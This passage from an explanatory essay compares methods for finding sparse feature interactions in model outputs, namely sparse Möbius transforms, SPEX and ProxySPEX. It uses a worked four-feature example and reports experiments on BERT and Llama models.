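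Suppose we sample the shared model only on {1,2} and the full set N, and require an exact fit. The equations are 3α({1,2}) + 3α(N) = 12 and 3α({1,2}) + 15α(N) = 24, which give α({1,2}) = 3 and α(N) = 1. The sets {1}, {2} and {1,2} then score 4 each, and the other twelve sets score 1 each. The scores sum to 24, but the four-way term gets 1 instead of 12. The resulting Shapley values are 8.25, 8.25, 3.75 and 3.75, a reasonable approximation from two outputs and a baseline.

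The example is consistent with the reported experiments. In simulated games, Mohammadi and colleagues estimated Shapley values more accurately than KernelSHAP did, especially from small samples. The experiments tested the Shapley values, which can be accurate even when they are computed from a poor list of terms.

To find important interactions, they suggest a variant that penalises non-zero values of α. I doubt this is the right kind of simplicity. A single non-zero α(S) gives the same score to every subset of S. But a model whose only term is 12x₁x₂x₃x₄ needs all fifteen values of α, alternating between 12 and −12. The penalty therefore discourages the pattern in which a large set has a term and its subsets have none.

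### Searching for a few terms among very many

The sparse Möbius transform in *Learning to Understand* directly assumes that only K Möbius scores are non-zero. It measures sums of scores over groups of sets and then works out which sets have the non-zero scores.

On the shared model, we can keep features 2 and 4 present and switch only features 1 and 3. Four outputs then give four sums, one for each way in which a set can contain features 1 and 3. We repeat the measurement with feature 2 absent, and again with feature 4 absent:

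| Sets that contain | Sum with 2 and 4 present | Sum without 2 | Sum without 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither 1 nor 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 but not 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 but not 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both 1 and 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The 12 in the last row drops to zero if we remove either feature 2 or feature 4, so it belongs to {1,2,3,4}. The 2 in the first row drops to zero without feature 2 but stays the same without feature 4, so it belongs to {2}. The 10 drops to 4 without feature 2. A single term would either stay the same or drop to zero, so this group must contain more than one term.

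To separate {1} from {1,2}, we form new groups by switching features 2 and 3. The group of sets that contain neither feature has a sum of 4, which belongs to {1}. Subtracting this from the 10 leaves 6 for {1,2}. This procedure uses nearly all the outputs when there are four features, but only a tiny fraction of them in models with many features.

If the K non-zero terms are at random locations among all sets, the number of model calls grows as K · n. If no term has more than t features, the number grows as K · t · log n, and a noise-tolerant version of the algorithm has the same growth rate. Under these theorems, the probability of exact recovery approaches 1 as n and K grow. In simulations with 1,000 features and 100 random terms, the algorithm recovered every term.

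The tests on trained models used only about 20 features so that the full transform was available for comparison. A few thousand Möbius scores reproduced the outputs of a breast-cancer classifier and two BERT language models almost perfectly. In the sentiment and cancer tasks, the sparse list of Möbius scores was clearly more faithful than the same number of Shapley or Banzhaf values. The gap was smaller for multiple-choice questions, probably because a single sentence usually contained the answer.

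A year later, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) reported in *SPEX* that this algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. Kang also led the earlier work, which makes this admission credible. Even when a trained model has few large terms, it has many small ones, which disturb the search as noise would.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients instead. The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the average of all 2ⁿ outputs, with a plus sign when the mask keeps an even number of features from T and a minus sign when it keeps an odd number. This averaging reduces noise, whereas the Möbius sum increases it. Multiplying F(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction score. For feature 1 of the shared model, F is −4.25, so the Banzhaf value is 8.5.

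The Möbius scores follow from

d(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over all T that contain S

This conversion is straightforward, as Kang and colleagues say, but it amplifies errors again. An error in the coefficient of a five-feature set becomes 32 times as large in that set's Möbius score. SPEX avoids this problem only to the extent that it correctly sets the small coefficients to zero.

Its masks also produce sums over groups of coefficients. Additional masks change the signs of the coefficients in a pattern that identifies each set, and a decoder for error-correcting codes recovers the pattern despite interference from smaller coefficients. The experiments used about 3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log₂ n model calls, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 features. The inputs included film reviews of more than 1,000 words and question-answering passages with up to 127 sentences or 1,024 words. The models were DistilBERT,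 a small version of BERT, and Llama-3.2-3B.

Faithfulness here is the share of variance in the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs that the fitted function explains. On long inputs, SPEX improved faithfulness by up to about 20% over methods that score only single features. On short inputs, SPEX matched the best interaction indices, which must list every possible interaction and so quickly become too slow as inputs get longer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse.

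*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matches the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls. It runs the model on random masks, fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs, and extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' faithfulness. With budgets of 2 to 8 times n · log₂ n calls, or about 9,000 to 37,000 for a 512-word review, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a regression on single features that sets small coefficients to zero. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets.

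| Method | Main assumption | Model calls | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Möbius transform | K non-zero Möbius scores, at random locations | order of K · n, or K · t · log n for terms of at most t features | 1,000 simulated features; about 20 in trained models |
| SPEX | few large Fourier coefficients, mostly for small sets | about 38,000 for 1,000 features | more than 1,000 words |
| ProxySPEX | the same, with large sets accompanied by their subsets | 2 to 8 times n · log₂ n | up to 512 words |

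ProxySPEX relies on the assumption that interactions are hierarchical. For each set with a large Fourier coefficient, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues checked what fraction of the subsets with one feature fewer also had large coefficients. On samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the average was above 80%. This supports using trees, which learn such patterns easily, but it is little evidence that the interaction terms are hierarchical. The single term 12x₁x₂x₃x₄ produces a Fourier coefficient of size 0.75 for each of its sixteen subsets, including the empty one. It is therefore perfectly hierarchical by this measure, although its smaller subsets all have Möbius scores of zero.

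High faithfulness doesn't guarantee either property. If we keep only the shared model's four largest Fourier coefficients, which are those for the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1,2}, the faithfulness is 83%. Converting these coefficients gives Möbius scores of 4, 2 and 9 for {1}, {2} and {1,2}. The score for {1,2} is off by 3, and the scores add up to 15 instead of 24.

The gap could be larger on long inputs. A random mask of a 1,000-word review nearly always keeps between 450 and 550 words, so the test rarely includes inputs close to the full review or the empty one. Yet efficiency concerns the model's outputs on exactly those two inputs. Neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX forces its fitted function to match these outputs. One could add that constraint, but it might hide errors in the terms, as the pairs-only fit did.

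Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions with human labels. In one example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. This is encouraging, but *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the labels are an unstructured set of sentences, while SPEX returns combinations. Agreement with the labels therefore shows that the method found relevant text, but not that the model combines the text in the way the scores indicate.

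### How few interactions trained networks have

All of these methods for long inputs depend on sparsity, and the most direct evidence for it comes from Ren and colleagues. They chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and counted the Möbius scores larger than 5% of the largest. Of the 1,024 possible sets of words per sentence, an average of 29 passed this threshold for OPT-1.3B, 51 for LLaMA-7B and 30 for Aquila-7B, all older models. Their theorem allowed for averages as high as 198, 293 and 184.

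The comparison is fairer to the theorem than the theorem's first condition suggests, because the assumed limit on the order was nine, which ruled out only the set of all ten words. The condition that average confidence rises as more words become visible held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The remaining sentences averaged more interactions, between 43 and 80, but still far fewer than 1,024. The counts varied a lot, however. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, larger than the mean.

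The bound becomes weak when positive and negative interactions of the same order nearly cancel. Ren and colleagues also note that sparsity fails for noisy outputs, periodic functions, and tasks such as deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. They regard most of these cases as unusual for a trained classifier.

One item on their list, a model that needs only one of several interchangeable features, seems less unusual. With ten such features, the output has one OR interaction but 1,023 Möbius scores, each 1 or −1. Ren and colleagues suggest removing such patterns before looking for sparse interactions. That may produce a shorter explanation, but it changes which terms count as the model's own. The letter-joining prompt shows how easily redundancy arises in language, since all seven of its Möbius scores were more than half as large as the largest.

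Bordt and von Luxburg measured high-order interactions in tabular classifiers, so sparsity may be common in language models without holding for machine learning models in general.

The number of terms that counts as "few" also matters. In *Learning to Understand*, almost perfect faithfulness to the trained models required a few thousand Möbius scores with about 20 features. That is well under 1% of the roughly one million possible scores, few enough for an algorithm to handle but too many for a person to read. Ren and colleagues used a different threshold and only ten words, so their counts don't show how the number grows with input length.
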